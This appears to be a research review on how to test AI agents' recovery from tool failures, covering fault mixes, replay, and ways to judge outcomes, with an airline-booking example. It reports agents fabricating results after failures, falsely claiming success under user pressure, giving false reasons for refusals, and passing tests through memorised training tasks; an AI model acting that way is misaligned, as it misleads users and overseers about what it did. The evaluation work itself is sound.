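An agent could detect many of these faults with extra queries. For example, the number of records that meet a condition and the number that don't should add up to the total. When Dip and colleagues told the models to run this check, wrong answers fell to between 2.5% and 6.9%. But correct answers on fault-free tasks also fell, to between 15% and 29%, apparently because the models mostly refused to give a number.

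A tool that ignores a condition in a request is a realistic fault. Dip and colleagues sent requests with plausible mistakes to 15 public research services, and 10 of them ignored a misnamed condition and returned the full count without a warning. The other kinds of fault in their catalogue test imitate known types of bug, but the researchers didn't measure how common those bugs are.

These results show that a recent model can be nearly perfect with working tools and still pass along most silent errors of this kind. The test didn't include timeouts or error messages, so it doesn't show how the model handles them. Models newer than GPT-5.6 are already in use, so the exact percentages may be out of date.

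### Does recovery improve with model size?

Zhu and colleagues report that recovery improves 3.66 times more slowly with model size than task success without faults. They fitted a straight line to each measure across six open-weight models. For every tenfold increase in size, success without faults rose by 17.85 percentage points and recovery by 4.88.

The fitted line is based on only six models, from four companies with different training methods. Two of the models belong to the same family. Qwen3.5-397B is about eleven times the size of Qwen3.5-35B, so the line predicts that it will complete about 19 points more of the fault-free tasks. It completed 0.5 points more in one set of runs and 6.5 more in another. Its recovery from permanent explicit failures was 5 and 7 points higher, slightly more than the gain in task success. Much of the apparent effect of size may therefore come from differences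 between companies, and 3.66 isn't a reliable constant.

Other tests also support the weaker conclusion that a larger model doesn't necessarily recover better. Iannillo and colleagues compared two versions of the open model gpt-oss, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, in three kinds of agent software. When tools failed, the larger model kept no greater share of its fault-free score than the smaller one. It finished 91.1% of runs and the smaller one finished 95.6%, though that difference could be due to chance. In the catalogue test, GPT-5.6 Sol was the most accurate model in its family without faults but gave wrong answers most often with them.

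Stronger models may still make better use of a warning. Sol's wrong answers fell from 89% to 11% when the harness included a warning that a count had failed a check. Terra's fell only from 62% to 54%, and Luna's didn't fall. A better model could therefore recover much better from failures that come with a warning but no better from silent ones, and a single figure for "fault tolerance" would average the two kinds of failure.

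### The same error in a different form

Woo and colleagues kept the text of a tool error the same and varied how the software presented it to the model. Usually the error stays in the tool's reply. In other versions, the software repeated it in a note within a user message, added a sentence of advice such as "retrying should work", or deleted the failed call from the conversation. They tested 13 open models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each model gave exactly the same output when they repeated a run, so random variation couldn't explain the differences between the versions.

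In the first study, six models encountered errors that a retry would fix. When the error stayed in the tool's reply, five of them repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. When the software deleted the failed call and put the same error in a note, those five almost always repeated the call. Moving the error helped even when the note contained no advice.

The same change made results much worse when retrying could never work. Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped in 95% of cases when the error was in the tool's reply, but in only 2% when the software replaced the failed call with a note, even though the note advised it to tell the user. When the software kept the failed call and put the note in a new message after it, the model stopped every time. Stronger wording did not help a smaller Llama model, which carried on in all 60 cases even when the note told it not to call any tool again.

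Woo and colleagues then built the third version, which keeps the failed call and adds a new message, into the software that runs the model. On ToolMaze's explicit errors, this raised success by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion, but it made no measurable difference on Kraishan's tasks. The gains may have been modest partly because the software had to infer the kind of error from its wording, and it gave the right advice for only 30% of ToolMaze's explicit errors.

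These are fairly small models, but delivery also affects larger ones. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 models on ToolMaze's silent failures, attaching a note to each suspicious result to name the problem and the tools that could help. Woo and colleagues report that success rose from 10.9% to 28.1%. Dip and colleagues found that seven open models given only a warning still gave wrong counts 70% of the time. With the same fault and warning, adding a line to the prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" cut this to 18%.

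"The booking service returns a 503 error" is an incomplete entry in a fault model because it doesn't specify what the harness passes to the AI model. A 503 is a standard code for a service that is temporarily unavailable. One harness might pass on the code and the full message, while another might write "Something went wrong" or delete the failed call. The AI model therefore receives different inputs for the same service failure and may react differently. A recovery rate measured with one of these forms applies only to that form. If the deployed harness uses another, the failure falls outside the tested fault model, even though the tester injected the right error at the service.

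The simplest approach for the airline is to inject the error at the booking service or on the network and let the real harness turn it into text. If testers write the error directly into the model's context, they have to copy the harness's wording, position and message structure. ToolMaze returns errors as a status code, a short message and an error type, so its results are most relevant to harnesses that do the same.

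Better delivery can also encourage unsafe retries. Woo and colleagues did not test side effects, and they recommend advising a retry only when repeating the call is known to be safe.

### Which fault mixes come from field data?

MCP-Injector is the only one of these tests whose mix of faults comes from records of real problems. Iannillo and colleagues collected discussions from 1,774 public software projects that provide tools through the Model Context Protocol, and used GPT-4o to sort 57,240 of them by failure type and persistence. Most described no failure. The 13,824 with a clear type and persistence determined how often the test injects each fault. Two researchers labelled 117 of the discussions by hand to check the sorting.

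Explicit errors made up 71% of these failures, silently wrong data 19%, and delays or missing replies 10%. The researchers call the result a stress profile and say it doesn't represent failure rates in operation. People tend to report lasting, reproducible problems, which helps explain why 91% of the failures were permanent and fewer than 1% were transient. A timeout that disappears on the second attempt rarely leads to a report, and neither does an unnoticed false confirmation.

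With this mix, the average task completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The lower score isn't a recovery rate. Each task relied on a single tool provider, and two thirds of the faults were permanent error messages, so some tasks may have become impossible. An agent that stopped and reported the problem could still have scored low.

The other tests have no comparable basis for their proportions. Gupta gives no source for the weights in ReliabilityBench, and Zhu and colleagues use equal numbers of each kind of failure to compare the kinds.

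The average recovery rate calculated from ToolMaze's results depends heavily on the mix of failures. It is 41% if the four kinds of failure have equal weight, and 37% if they are weighted by their proportions in the GitHub reports, leaving out delays and missing replies and treating intermittent failures as transient. It would be 76% if nine in ten failures were brief and explicit and the rest were evenly divided among the other three kinds.

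## What does deterministic replay prove about an agent?

Some of these tests allow replay, in which the tester runs a task again with the same tool responses and the same injected fault. Anyone who doubts a result can then check it, which is useful when the result supports a certificate. However, replay controls only what the tools return, and the agent may respond differently each time.

### Replaying a fault in a simulator

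ToolMisuseBench, the test by Sigdel and Baral, uses simulated tools for databases, search, files and scheduling. Each task has a starting state, a definition of success, limits on steps and retries, and a fault plan written in advance. A run works as follows:

1. The simulator loads the starting state and a seed, a number that fixes every "random" choice it will make.
2. The agent proposes a tool call, and the simulator checks that the arguments have the right form.
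3. The simulator compares the call with the fault plan. A rule in the plan can apply to a particular tool, to its nth call, to calls with certain arguments, or to a share of calls that the seed selects.
4. If a rule applies, the simulator produces the planned fault. Otherwise the tool acts and the state changes.
5. At the end, the simulator checks the final state and the list of calls against the definition of success.

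An agent that makes the same calls always gets the same replies. The simulator can work out a sensible reply to any valid call, so the agent can also make different calls.

The faults are timeouts, rate limits, permission errors, changed tool interfaces and misleading error messages. Sigdel and Baral released 6,800 tasks, including 1,000 for testing. They ran three scripted programs on these and no language models, so their results are better evidence about the test than about agents. All three programs completed 25% of the tasks. On tasks with timeouts, adding a repair step raised the recovery rate from 0% to 50%, but the share of tasks completed rose only from 49.9% to 50.2%. Reporting only the recovery rate would have made the repair step look far more useful than it was.

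### Replaying a fault from a recording

The software in *AgentCheck* can work with an airline's own tools, so nobody has to write a simulator. It takes these steps:

1. The agent performs the task with the real tools. AgentCheck saves every reply in a cache, labelled with the tool, the arguments and the number of the call.
2. The agent performs the task again. When a call matches a saved one, AgentCheck returns the saved reply.
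3. At one chosen call, AgentCheck alters the reply, for instance by replacing it with a timeout.
4. Once the agent departs from the recorded calls, its later calls go to the real tools.
5. The tester can then add a fix, such as automatic retries, and run the task a third time with the same fault.

Suppose the airline agent makes four calls in the recorded run. It looks up the booking, searches for Tuesday flights, changes the booking, and looks it up again to confirm the change. The tester replaces the reply to the third call with a timeout. The rest of the replay then depends on the agent's fourth call.

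| Fourth call after the timeout | Is it in the cache? | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the booking | Yes, as the fourth recorded call | "Tuesday" |
| Send the change again | No, the recorded run sent it only once | Whatever the real service returns |
| Search for a Wednesday flight | No | Whatever the real service returns |

If the agent looks up the booking, the cached result shows that the change went through. That is right for case (b), in which the airline makes the change and the reply gets lost, but wrong for case (a), in which nothing happened. To test case (a), a tester must alter the later lookup as well.

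If the agent resends the change, the request reaches a booking service that the recorded run has already altered. The traveller is on the Tuesday flight and has paid one fee, which again fits case (b). Resetting the booking to Monday would fit case (a), but a saved reply of "Tuesday" would then contradict the service's records. The cache and the service must match, and nothing in the recording ensures that they do. The paper advises using live comparisons only with tools that cannot change anything or with isolated copies.

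Other replay systems handle unmatched calls differently. The system in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) has a strict mode that stops with an error at the first event that differs from the record. This works for checking that a program still behaves as before, but it is little use for studying recovery, because a recovering agent usually has to do something it didn't do in the fault-free run. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, recommends that testers state a rule for unmatched calls in advance and reset any simulated state between attempts, both of which are easier with a simulator.

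### What still varies

Even when every tool reply is fixed, the language model can produce different output from one replay to the next. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for each candidate. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the most likely one. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely token, so identical requests should produce identical answers.

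Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that an open Qwen model gave 80 different answers when asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

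The cause is that computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests in the batch affects the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one ranks higher, so the answer depends partly on how busy the server is.

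In an agent, one different token can lead to a different tool call, which returns different information. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the effect by running six combinations of model and harness ten times each on 500 programming tasks, both at temperature zero and at the models' usual settings. At temperature zero, one agent solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks, depending on the run. With the same model in a different harness, two runs of one task had identical reasoning for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

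Results on individual tasks vary much more between runs than these totals do. Another agent, run at temperature zero, solved an average of 35.4% of the tasks per run, but would have solved about 60% at least once in five attempts. So a tester who replays one fault once and sees the agent recover learns only that it can recover.

Testers who run the model on their own computers can remove this source of variation. When Thinking Machines Lab changed the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the output, all 1,000 answers were identical, but a separate speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a later version. That version also accepts a seed for each request, which makes runs repeatable above temperature zero.

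Customers of a hosted model usually don't have this option, and some can't set the temperature. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says the model ignores that setting. The provider may also change the system behind a model's name, which is why *NovaFabric* (2026), a paper on recording agent runs, calls repeating a prompt a month later "a new experiment".

Two other sources of variation are outside the agent. If another language model plays the traveller, its wording may change between runs. Once the agent's calls no longer match the cache, the real tools may return a new fare or report that the flight is full.

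Variation in the agent can change which fault the tester injects. In an experiment without faults, Khatchadourian had Claude Sonnet 4 handle 50 data problems three times each, at the provider's default temperature. It reached the same decision all three times in 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order in only 26%, so a rule such as "time out the third call" might affect a fare lookup in one run and a payment in the next. Naming the tool and its arguments in the rule avoids this problem.

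### Replaying a run and replaying a fault

"Replay" can refer to two different experiments. One replays a whole run, returning the recorded model outputs as well as the recorded tool replies. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, did this 20 times for each of six recorded incidents, including a mistaken refund and the deletion of a production file, and every repetition was identical. Working software guarantees this result, because no model makes any new decisions. If the airline agent recovered in the recording, it will recover in all 20 replays, but they are still evidence of only one recovery.

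Replaying a fault means giving an agent the same fault and letting it decide afresh what to do. Only this kind of replay can estimate how often the agent recovers, and it needs many runs of each fault. The tester can rerun the task from the beginning, or keep the recorded steps up to the fault and let the model continue from there. Keeping the recorded steps ensures that the fault arrives in exactly the same situation, but it leaves out other routes the agent might have taken to that point.

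Some models also restrict how testers can edit a saved run. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that the company's software checks whether anything before a block of the model's reasoning has changed since the model wrote that block. A tester can alter the latest tool reply and continue, because that reply comes after the reasoning. If the tester alters an earlier reply and keeps the later steps, the edited run fails the check and the request may return an error.

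### What replay is good for

AgentCheck comes with 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 types of fault. Four types stop a tool from working properly, four make it return poor data, and four are security attacks, such as hidden instructions in a tool's reply. The paper tested five agents, all at temperature zero. They were built on four models, most of which are no longer recent.

| Agent | Tool doesn't work (of 40) | Poor data (of 40) | Security attack (of 40) | Total (of 120) |
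|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39 | 29 | 37 | 105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, simple harness | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ReAct harness | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 | 35 | 89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 | 13 | 38 | 77 |

An agent can pass a timeout scenario by admitting that the tool failed, without completing the task, so these totals aren't recovery rates. Every agent also did well on the security scenarios, which obscures some of the differences between agents. Without those scenarios, DeepSeek passed 68 of 80 and Llama passed 39.

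Replay is most useful for showing what a change to an agent does. On Llama, the paper tested a fix that catches a tool's error and retries the call before the model sees the error. The agent then passed 10 of 10 timeout scenarios, up from 3. Passes in scenarios with out-of-date data stayed at 3 or 4 of 10 with every fix tested, because a reply that looks normal doesn't trigger a retry. In one timeout scenario, the agent had invented the result of a check that never finished. With the retry, the agent received the real result and reported it. The task and the fault were the same, so the retry is the obvious explanation.

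Smaller differences need more caution. The paper reran 36 scenarios, got identical verdicts, and concluded that differences between runs come from the fault, not noise. But the same Llama agent without any fix passed 77 scenarios in the comparison of agents and only 72 in the experiment on fixes. The results by fault type imply that at least nine verdicts changed. For server errors, the agent passed 8 of 10 the first time and 5 of 10 the second, so the apparent gain from retrying could be two scenarios or five. The timeout result is more reliable because the starting score was 3 both times.

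Running the agent many times with and without a fault separates the fault's effect from chance. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) keeps the recorded steps up to a chosen point, changes one thing, lets the agent continue repeatedly, and compares how often each outcome occurs. If the airline agent charges a second fee in 30 of 100 runs after a timeout and in 1 of 100 after a normal reply, the timeout is responsible for nearly all of the extra fees. Shah has tested the method on artificial examples with known causes, which are much easier than a real agent.

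Replaying the same faults against two versions of an agent also makes the comparison more sensitive, because fixed tool replies remove differences in results that have nothing to do with the agents. Suppose the new version recovers from 10 more of 200 faults than the old one. If their results differed on only 14 faults, the new version did better on 12 and worse on 2. Two equally good versions would produce a split at least that uneven about 1% of the time. If their results differed on 40 faults, the split would be 25 to 15, and the chance would be about 15%.

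The model's own randomness adds disagreements back. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) notes that the usual test for such pairs treats each outcome as fixed, so it doesn't measure how much a repeated run would differ. Repeated runs would measure this, but many may be needed. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a two-point improvement on their 500 tasks takes about nine full runs per agent, and a one-point improvement about 36.

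Replay also lets engineers turn an incident into a regression test, which checks after every change that an old problem hasn't returned. Chawla and Koul keep the recorded model output that led to a harmful action and run the current tool code against it. To see what such tests catch, they made 192 small changes to the tools' safety checks. The tests caught all 51 changes that let the recorded harmful action through. But no test built from those recordings could have caught another 110 changes, because each recording contains only one input. For example, a recorded refund of $5,000 can't show whether someone has raised the limit from $100 to $1,000. And when the researchers replayed every recorded reply, including the tool's, they caught none of the changes, because the tool's code never ran.

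A complete recording is still useful for an audit, even if the model might act differently today. An investigator can see which replies the agent received before it charged a second fee.

### Why repeatability doesn't make a test representative

A repeatable fault can still behave differently from faults in real use. When AgentCheck injected permission errors, retrying raised Llama's passes from 3 of 10 to 10 of 10. AgentCheck alters only one call, so the error is gone when the agent tries again. A real permission error would normally remain until someone changed the permissions. An airline that relied on this result would expect retries to fix a problem they can't fix, and replaying the scenarios would only reproduce the misleading result.

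A repeatable score still depends on the mix of faults in the test. In ToolMisuseBench, the three programs completed about half the tasks with timeouts or changed interfaces, and none of those with permission errors or rate limits. Their overall score of 25% is the average of these four results, so a different mix would have changed it.

Repeated runs can also make an estimate look more precise than it is. Suppose the airline replays 100 faults 50 times each, and its agent always recovers from 90 of them and never from the other 10. The recovery rate is 90%, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, because the test contains only 100 different faults. Treating the 5,000 runs as independent would wrongly shrink that margin to about 0.8 points. Even the 6-point margin is valid only if the airline drew the 100 faults at random from those its agent will meet.

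Making an agent more repeatable can make the test less realistic. With the same harness, one agent tested by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature of 1.0 but only 20.4% at zero. If the airline's agent runs at 1.0 in real use, the airline should test it at 1.0 and accept the variation, or use several seeds where the software allows it.

### Training on the test

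Developers can also train on a fixed public test, either deliberately or because its tasks ended up in training data collected from the internet. The agent could then pass by remembering which call fails, without getting better at recovery.

AgentCheck adapted 36 of its scenarios from ToolMisuseBench, which includes 5,000 tasks meant for training. One of these scenarios asks the agent to create a file called "status_train_3370.txt", a name that suggests the scenario came from the training tasks. An agent trained on those tasks may therefore have already practised versions of some AgentCheck scenarios.

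Sigdel and Baral's generator can use fresh seeds to produce new tasks with different details, and an agent that had merely memorised the old tasks would do worse on them. But an agent can also learn patterns shared by all the generator's tasks. ToolMisuseBench applies a fault before the tool acts, so retrying after a timeout appears always to be safe there, as it is in ReliabilityBench and ToolMaze. An agent trained on such tasks could learn to retry every payment that times out, and fresh seeds would never expose the habit.

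An evaluator therefore also needs to withhold fault plans that differ in kind from the public ones, such as a lost reply after a payment or two failures with the same cause. Outsiders can't check a secret test, but the evaluator can publish a digital fingerprint of the plans before the test and the plans afterwards, so that anyone can replay the faults and confirm that the plans weren't changed. The published plans can still serve as regression tests, but the next version of the agent needs new ones.

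## How can a test tell whether an agent has recovered?

After each run, the tester uses a procedure called an oracle to decide whether the agent recovered. The simplest oracle checks whether the agent completed the task, but this doesn't show whether it recovered. The agent may have completed the task without encountering a fault, or it may have responded to a fault by stopping safely before the task was complete.

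### Seven possible outcomes

Suppose the tester makes the booking tool fail while the airline agent is moving a traveller to the Tuesday flight. The run can end in at least seven ways.

| Outcome | Airline example | Recovery? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never meets the fault | It finishes before the call that was due to fail | Leave it out |
| The fault is harmless | The tool returns a wrong fare that the agent never uses | Report the rate with and without such runs |
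| The agent notices and repairs | It looks up the booking after a timeout and safely sends the change again | Yes |
| The agent notices and reports | "I could not confirm the change, so please phone the airline" | Yes, as a safe stop |
| The agent doesn't notice | It passes on a false confirmation | No |
| The agent invents a result | After a timeout, it tells the traveller that the change went through | No |
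| The agent repairs but does harm | The traveller has a Tuesday seat and has paid two fees | No |

An oracle that checks only for a Tuesday booking would pass a run that incurred two fees, which blind retries can cause. It would fail both an agent that falsely confirmed the booking and one that honestly reported the failure, although AgentCheck would pass the honest report.

Testers are inconsistent in how they treat runs in which the agent never meets the fault. This happened in 55 of the 450 runs that Iannillo and colleagues set up with a fault, and leaving those runs out increases the average drop in task score from 60% to 67%. In 17 of the 55, the agent gave a plausible answer without calling any tool. Kraishan excluded runs in which the fault never occurred, which made up more than a quarter of the runs for two of the four fault types. Kaynar and colleagues kept such runs in their results,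 118 out of 2,100. The recovery rates in these studies therefore measure slightly different things.

A fault can also reach the harness without reaching the model. In one experiment from AgentFaultBench, Gupta injected rate limits into 48 runs with GPT-4o mini and let the harness retry automatically. None of the recorded requests to the model contained the errors, and 46 of the runs succeeded fully. An airline could count those 46 runs as recoveries by the whole system, but not as evidence of how the model handles a rate limit.

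Noticing a fault is also different from recovering from it. Kraishan compared three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with versions that don't. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but recovered about equally often. Across all models, the recovery rate was 55.6% when the agent noticed the fault and 55.7% when it didn't. These overall rates are misleading because agents often missed wrong values, and wrong values rarely changed the final state. For a given type of fault, agents that noticed it did recover more often, but the link was weaker after Kraishan also accounted for differences between models.

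### Honest failures and invented results

Kaynar and colleagues designed their study to separate honest failures from fabrications. Their agents use eight tools that work with real files and databases and a local web server, so a permission error comes from the operating system, not from a script that imitates one. The researchers injected nine types of fault. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases had a 50% chance of clearing on each retry, while the other six, including denied permission and incomplete data, never cleared.

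Each of the 30 tasks had a known correct answer and a second way to reach it. A separate language model compared each final answer with the correct one and sorted the final answers into three groups. The results for the 2,100 faulted runs were as follows.

| Model | Correct | Honest failure | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
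| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |

An oracle that measures only task success can miss differences in how often agents fabricate. DeepSeek and Claude Haiku had similar shares of correct answers, but Haiku fabricated more than three times as often. When the researchers stopped the agents from writing out their reasoning, the share of correct answers hardly changed, from 45.6% to 45.5%, but fabrications rose from 17.3% to 25.6%.

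The type of fault mattered more than the model. Agents fabricated in 38.3% of runs with incomplete data and 15.3% of runs with denied permission. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues call this "silent ingestion", because the agent accepts bad data the first time it sees it. In 554 of the 609 runs where a tool returned incomplete or malformed data, agents repeated the call at most once.

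To check that the returned data caused the fabrication, the researchers kept the tool and the point of failure the same and changed only the reply. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the reply was incomplete, 19.8% when it was empty and 16.0% when it stated that the data was unavailable.

"Fabricated" covers different errors here. The agent that reported $32,000 added up the rows it had without detecting that some were missing. An agent that gives a figure after an explicit refusal is closer to inventing one. The distinction matters to an airline because the remedies differ, and a rule against inventing values can't help an agent that treats incomplete data as complete.

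This also explains why Kaynar and colleagues' Monitor helped so little with incomplete data. It recalculates totals from the rows the agent retrieved, so it would accept $32,000 as the right total for those rows. Across all faults, though, it raised the share of runs with correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, add another category, a refusal that gives a false reason. For example, an agent whose tool returned garbled data might say that it isn't allowed to change bookings. The refusal looks like a safe stop, but the traveller would have no reason to try again later. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an old model, for values that only a tool could supply, and made sure the tool never supplied them. With a typical business prompt, the model fabricated an answer or gave a false reason in 14.1% of 688 cases. The rate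 was 0% when the tool reported an error and 45.3% when it reported success but replaced the value with "[REDACTED]".

That 0% seems to conflict with *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), in which six models faced an obvious tool failure and people labelled the responses. Without special instructions, the models claimed success in 22.8% of responses. But in some tasks, the user insisted on a choice between fixed answers or asked the agent to hide the failure. Among the first three models tested, false claims of success reached 85% when the user forced a choice and were close to zero when the user was neutral or in a hurry. An airline's test therefore needs realistic numbers of impatient and insistent travellers, as well as realistic faults.

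Making the models fill in separate fields for status, evidence, limitations and next action cut false claims of success to 0.8%. But every task contained a failure, so the experiment can't show whether this format also makes agents report doubt about changes that worked.

### Checking the final state

An agent's statements can't change the airline's records, so many tests compare a database's final state with the expected one. AgentFaultBench shows what this comparison misses. Its agents work in a private copy of GitLab, a service that programmers use to store code and track problems. Each agent must read some files, check the existing problem reports, create one new report with a given text, write a summary file, verify the result and send a short reply in a fixed format. The injected faults include rate limits, bursts of server errors, a permission withdrawn partway through, and a forged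 reply reporting that verification succeeded.

Gupta scored the final state separately from the required steps and the reply. Both scores are known for 1,879 of the 1,944 runs planned for the main experiment. In 318 of these 1,879 runs, the agent left GitLab in the right state but didn't meet the full requirements. All 318 lacked a valid final reply, and in 311 the agent also skipped required reading.

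These failures may have causes other than poor recovery. In one group of 32 runs without faults, GPT-4.1 reached the right state every time but met the full requirements only 17 times. Testers therefore need to know how often an agent skips steps when there is no fault.

The forged verification shows why the extra checks are still worthwhile. In an earlier experiment with this fault, GPT-4o mini reached the right state in all 24 runs but met the full requirements in only one. A state check alone would have passed every run, even though in most of them the agent had no sound evidence that its work was correct. When reminded to take another turn before finishing, the agent met the full requirements in 23 of 24 runs.

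A strict oracle can also be unfair. When Gupta withdrew a permission partway through a task, the agent couldn't finish it, so it failed the full requirements even if it stopped and reported the problem.

A second, separately written program produced the same results as the original scoring in all 1,879 runs. This makes programming mistakes in the scoring less likely, but both programs used the same saved observations, so any error in collecting those observations would affect both. Nobody checked the labels by hand.

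Agents can also reach the right state improperly without an injected fault. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, examined successful runs on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and an online shop. In 27% to 78% of the successes, depending on the model and type of task, the agent committed a violation, such as misstating the company's rules or claiming to have done something it hadn't. GPT-5 judged the runs, so these percentages include its mistakes. When the researchers examined 131 cases by hand, they also found flaws in τ-bench, including tasks that didn't allow for every legitimate solution.

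Choosing the expected state can be difficult too. Kraishan compared each faulted run with a fault-free run of the same model on the same task. But two fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Runs with a timeout matched 59.6% of the time, so a tester who expected 100% would wrongly blame the timeout for all of the roughly 40% that ended differently. Only removing a tool clearly lowered the match rate, to 39.9%. For a booking change, the airline can avoid the problem by writing down what an acceptable result must contain, such as a Tuesday seat and a single fee.

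### What had the agent seen?

The final state doesn't show why an agent accepted a false confirmation. The agent may have ignored a record that contradicted the confirmation, or never looked. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses τ-bench's airline and shop tasks in a test designed to distinguish these two cases.

In each test case, a tool's reply makes a false claim about one fact. In the case closest to the running example, the airline tool reports that it has changed a reservation but leaves the reservation as it was. The researchers specify in advance what would count as evidence against the claim. It must meet five conditions:

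- Its source is at least as authoritative as the false reply.
- It concerns the same booking or item.
- It concerns the same request or the same state of the record.
- It comes from information that the injected fault didn't alter.
- Together with what the agent already knows about the task and its tools, it is enough to contradict the claim.

A lookup that still shows the Monday flight after the change meets all five, but one made before the change doesn't, because the booking was supposed to show Monday then.

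He and colleagues then record the timing of up to three events in each run. T_E is when the contrary evidence enters the model's context, and T_S is when the agent first uses the affected fact in a message or a tool call, rightly or wrongly. The evidence is early if T_E comes before T_S, late if it comes after, and absent if it never arrives. T_U is when the agent first uses the false claim as if it were true. Any run with such a use has "adopted" the fault. Looking something up to check a doubtful value doesn't count as adopting the fault.

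The researchers included a case only if they could show that some permitted series of calls would reveal the evidence before the agent first needed the fact. They built 120 cases, 30 for each of four kinds of false claim, and ran them on five models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic. They tested each model only on cases whose tasks it had first solved without a fault. This produced 1,191 faulted runs. The main analysis uses each model's first run of each case.

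The agents adopted the fault in 101 of the 141 runs with false confirmations.

| Contrary evidence | Runs | Adopted the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Before first use | 57 | 17 |
| After first use | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

So 44 of the 101 agents that adopted the fault saw contrary evidence, but only 17 saw it before acting. The overall adoption rate of 72% combines a rate of 30% among agents that saw the evidence before acting and 100% among the rest. The higher rate is unsurprising, because an agent that acts on "change confirmed" before checking has no reason to doubt it. Only the 17 runs show agents relying on a claim that contradicted records they had already seen.

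An agent can miss an error even when the evidence is in its context. In another set of cases, the tool gave a return date earlier than the outbound date, which was in the same reply. The agent adopted the impossible date in all 149 runs.

The agent's last message can also mislead. Of the 17 agents that had early evidence and still made the mistake, 14 were repeating the false claim at the end, while 26 of the 27 that saw the evidence late had dropped the claim. An oracle that checks only the last message would score the late group well, even though its agents had already relied on the false claim, perhaps in a message to the traveller. He and colleagues therefore separate preventing an error, correcting it later, and undoing its effects. SSCBench measures only the first two.

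### How an agent partly chooses its own test

A tester who flips a bit in a processor controls what goes wrong and when. In an agent test, the tester chooses the false confirmation, but whether any contrary evidence appears depends on the agent's next call, so two agents given the same fault can face different tests.

This happened in SSCBench, where GPT-5.6 Luna received a false confirmation but saw the unchanged reservation before using the result in all 29 of its runs. DeepSeek V4 Pro didn't see the reservation in any of its 30 runs, and accepted the false confirmation every time. These runs show that DeepSeek doesn't check, but not how it would respond to a record that contradicts the tool, because it never saw one.

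Replaying a fault with the same model and case doesn't guarantee the same test conditions. Of the 89 combinations of case and model that He and colleagues ran more than once, 11 changed timing category between repeats.

The interface also has a large effect. In a paired experiment, removing a cue that led agents to reread the reservation reduced the number of runs with early evidence from 54 of 115 to none. The number that adopted the fault rose from 76 to all 115. An airline could accidentally cause the same change by rewording a tool's reply.

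The overall recovery rate is still valid. Whether an agent checks its work is part of how good it is, so a certificate for the complete system can include that habit as long as the interface stays the same. But to claim that an agent corrects itself when the records contradict a tool, a tester needs runs in which that happened and should state how many there were, which for DeepSeek V4 Pro is zero.

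Comparing runs with early and late evidence also doesn't show exactly how much the evidence helps, because runs in which the agent checks may differ in other ways. He and colleagues tested the effect of evidence more directly by altering the records to agree with the false confirmation. The number of runs in which the agent adopted the false confirmation rose from 47 of 56 to all 56, so genuine evidence had prevented this in the other nine. A tester could also insert the correct record into every run at the same point, which would measure how well agents use evidence but not whether they look for it.

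### How reliable are automatic judges?

People can label outcomes by reading the full record of each run, but this is slow, so many testers use a language model instead. He et al. checked several automatic methods against human labels. Three people independently labelled 120 faulted runs, and a fourth settled their disagreements.

A language model reading the run records detected 56% of the runs in which the agent had adopted the fault. This rose to 83% when the researchers also told the model what the fault was and what evidence would contradict it. Even then, the model correctly identified the first mistaken use in only 49% of cases, which is too unreliable for deciding whether the contradicting evidence came before or after that use.

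False alarms were just as serious. An adapted version of AgentRx, a tool for diagnosing agent failures, found 82% of the runs with adopted faults, but it also flagged 16 of 30 runs in which the agent had handled the fault correctly. Suppose it were used to compare two agents, one that adopts 60 of 100 faults and one that adopts 5. At these error rates, it would report about 71 adopted faults for the first and 55 for the second, so the second would look only slightly better even though it adopts one-twelfth as many.

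The judge found at least 90% of adopted faults when contrary evidence appeared early or late in the run, but only 9% when none did. A false confirmation that misleads the agent can also mislead a judge that reads only what the agent read. At the 9% rate, the judge would flag about 3 of DeepSeek V4 Pro's 30 failures, so an agent that never checks would look better than one that checks too late.

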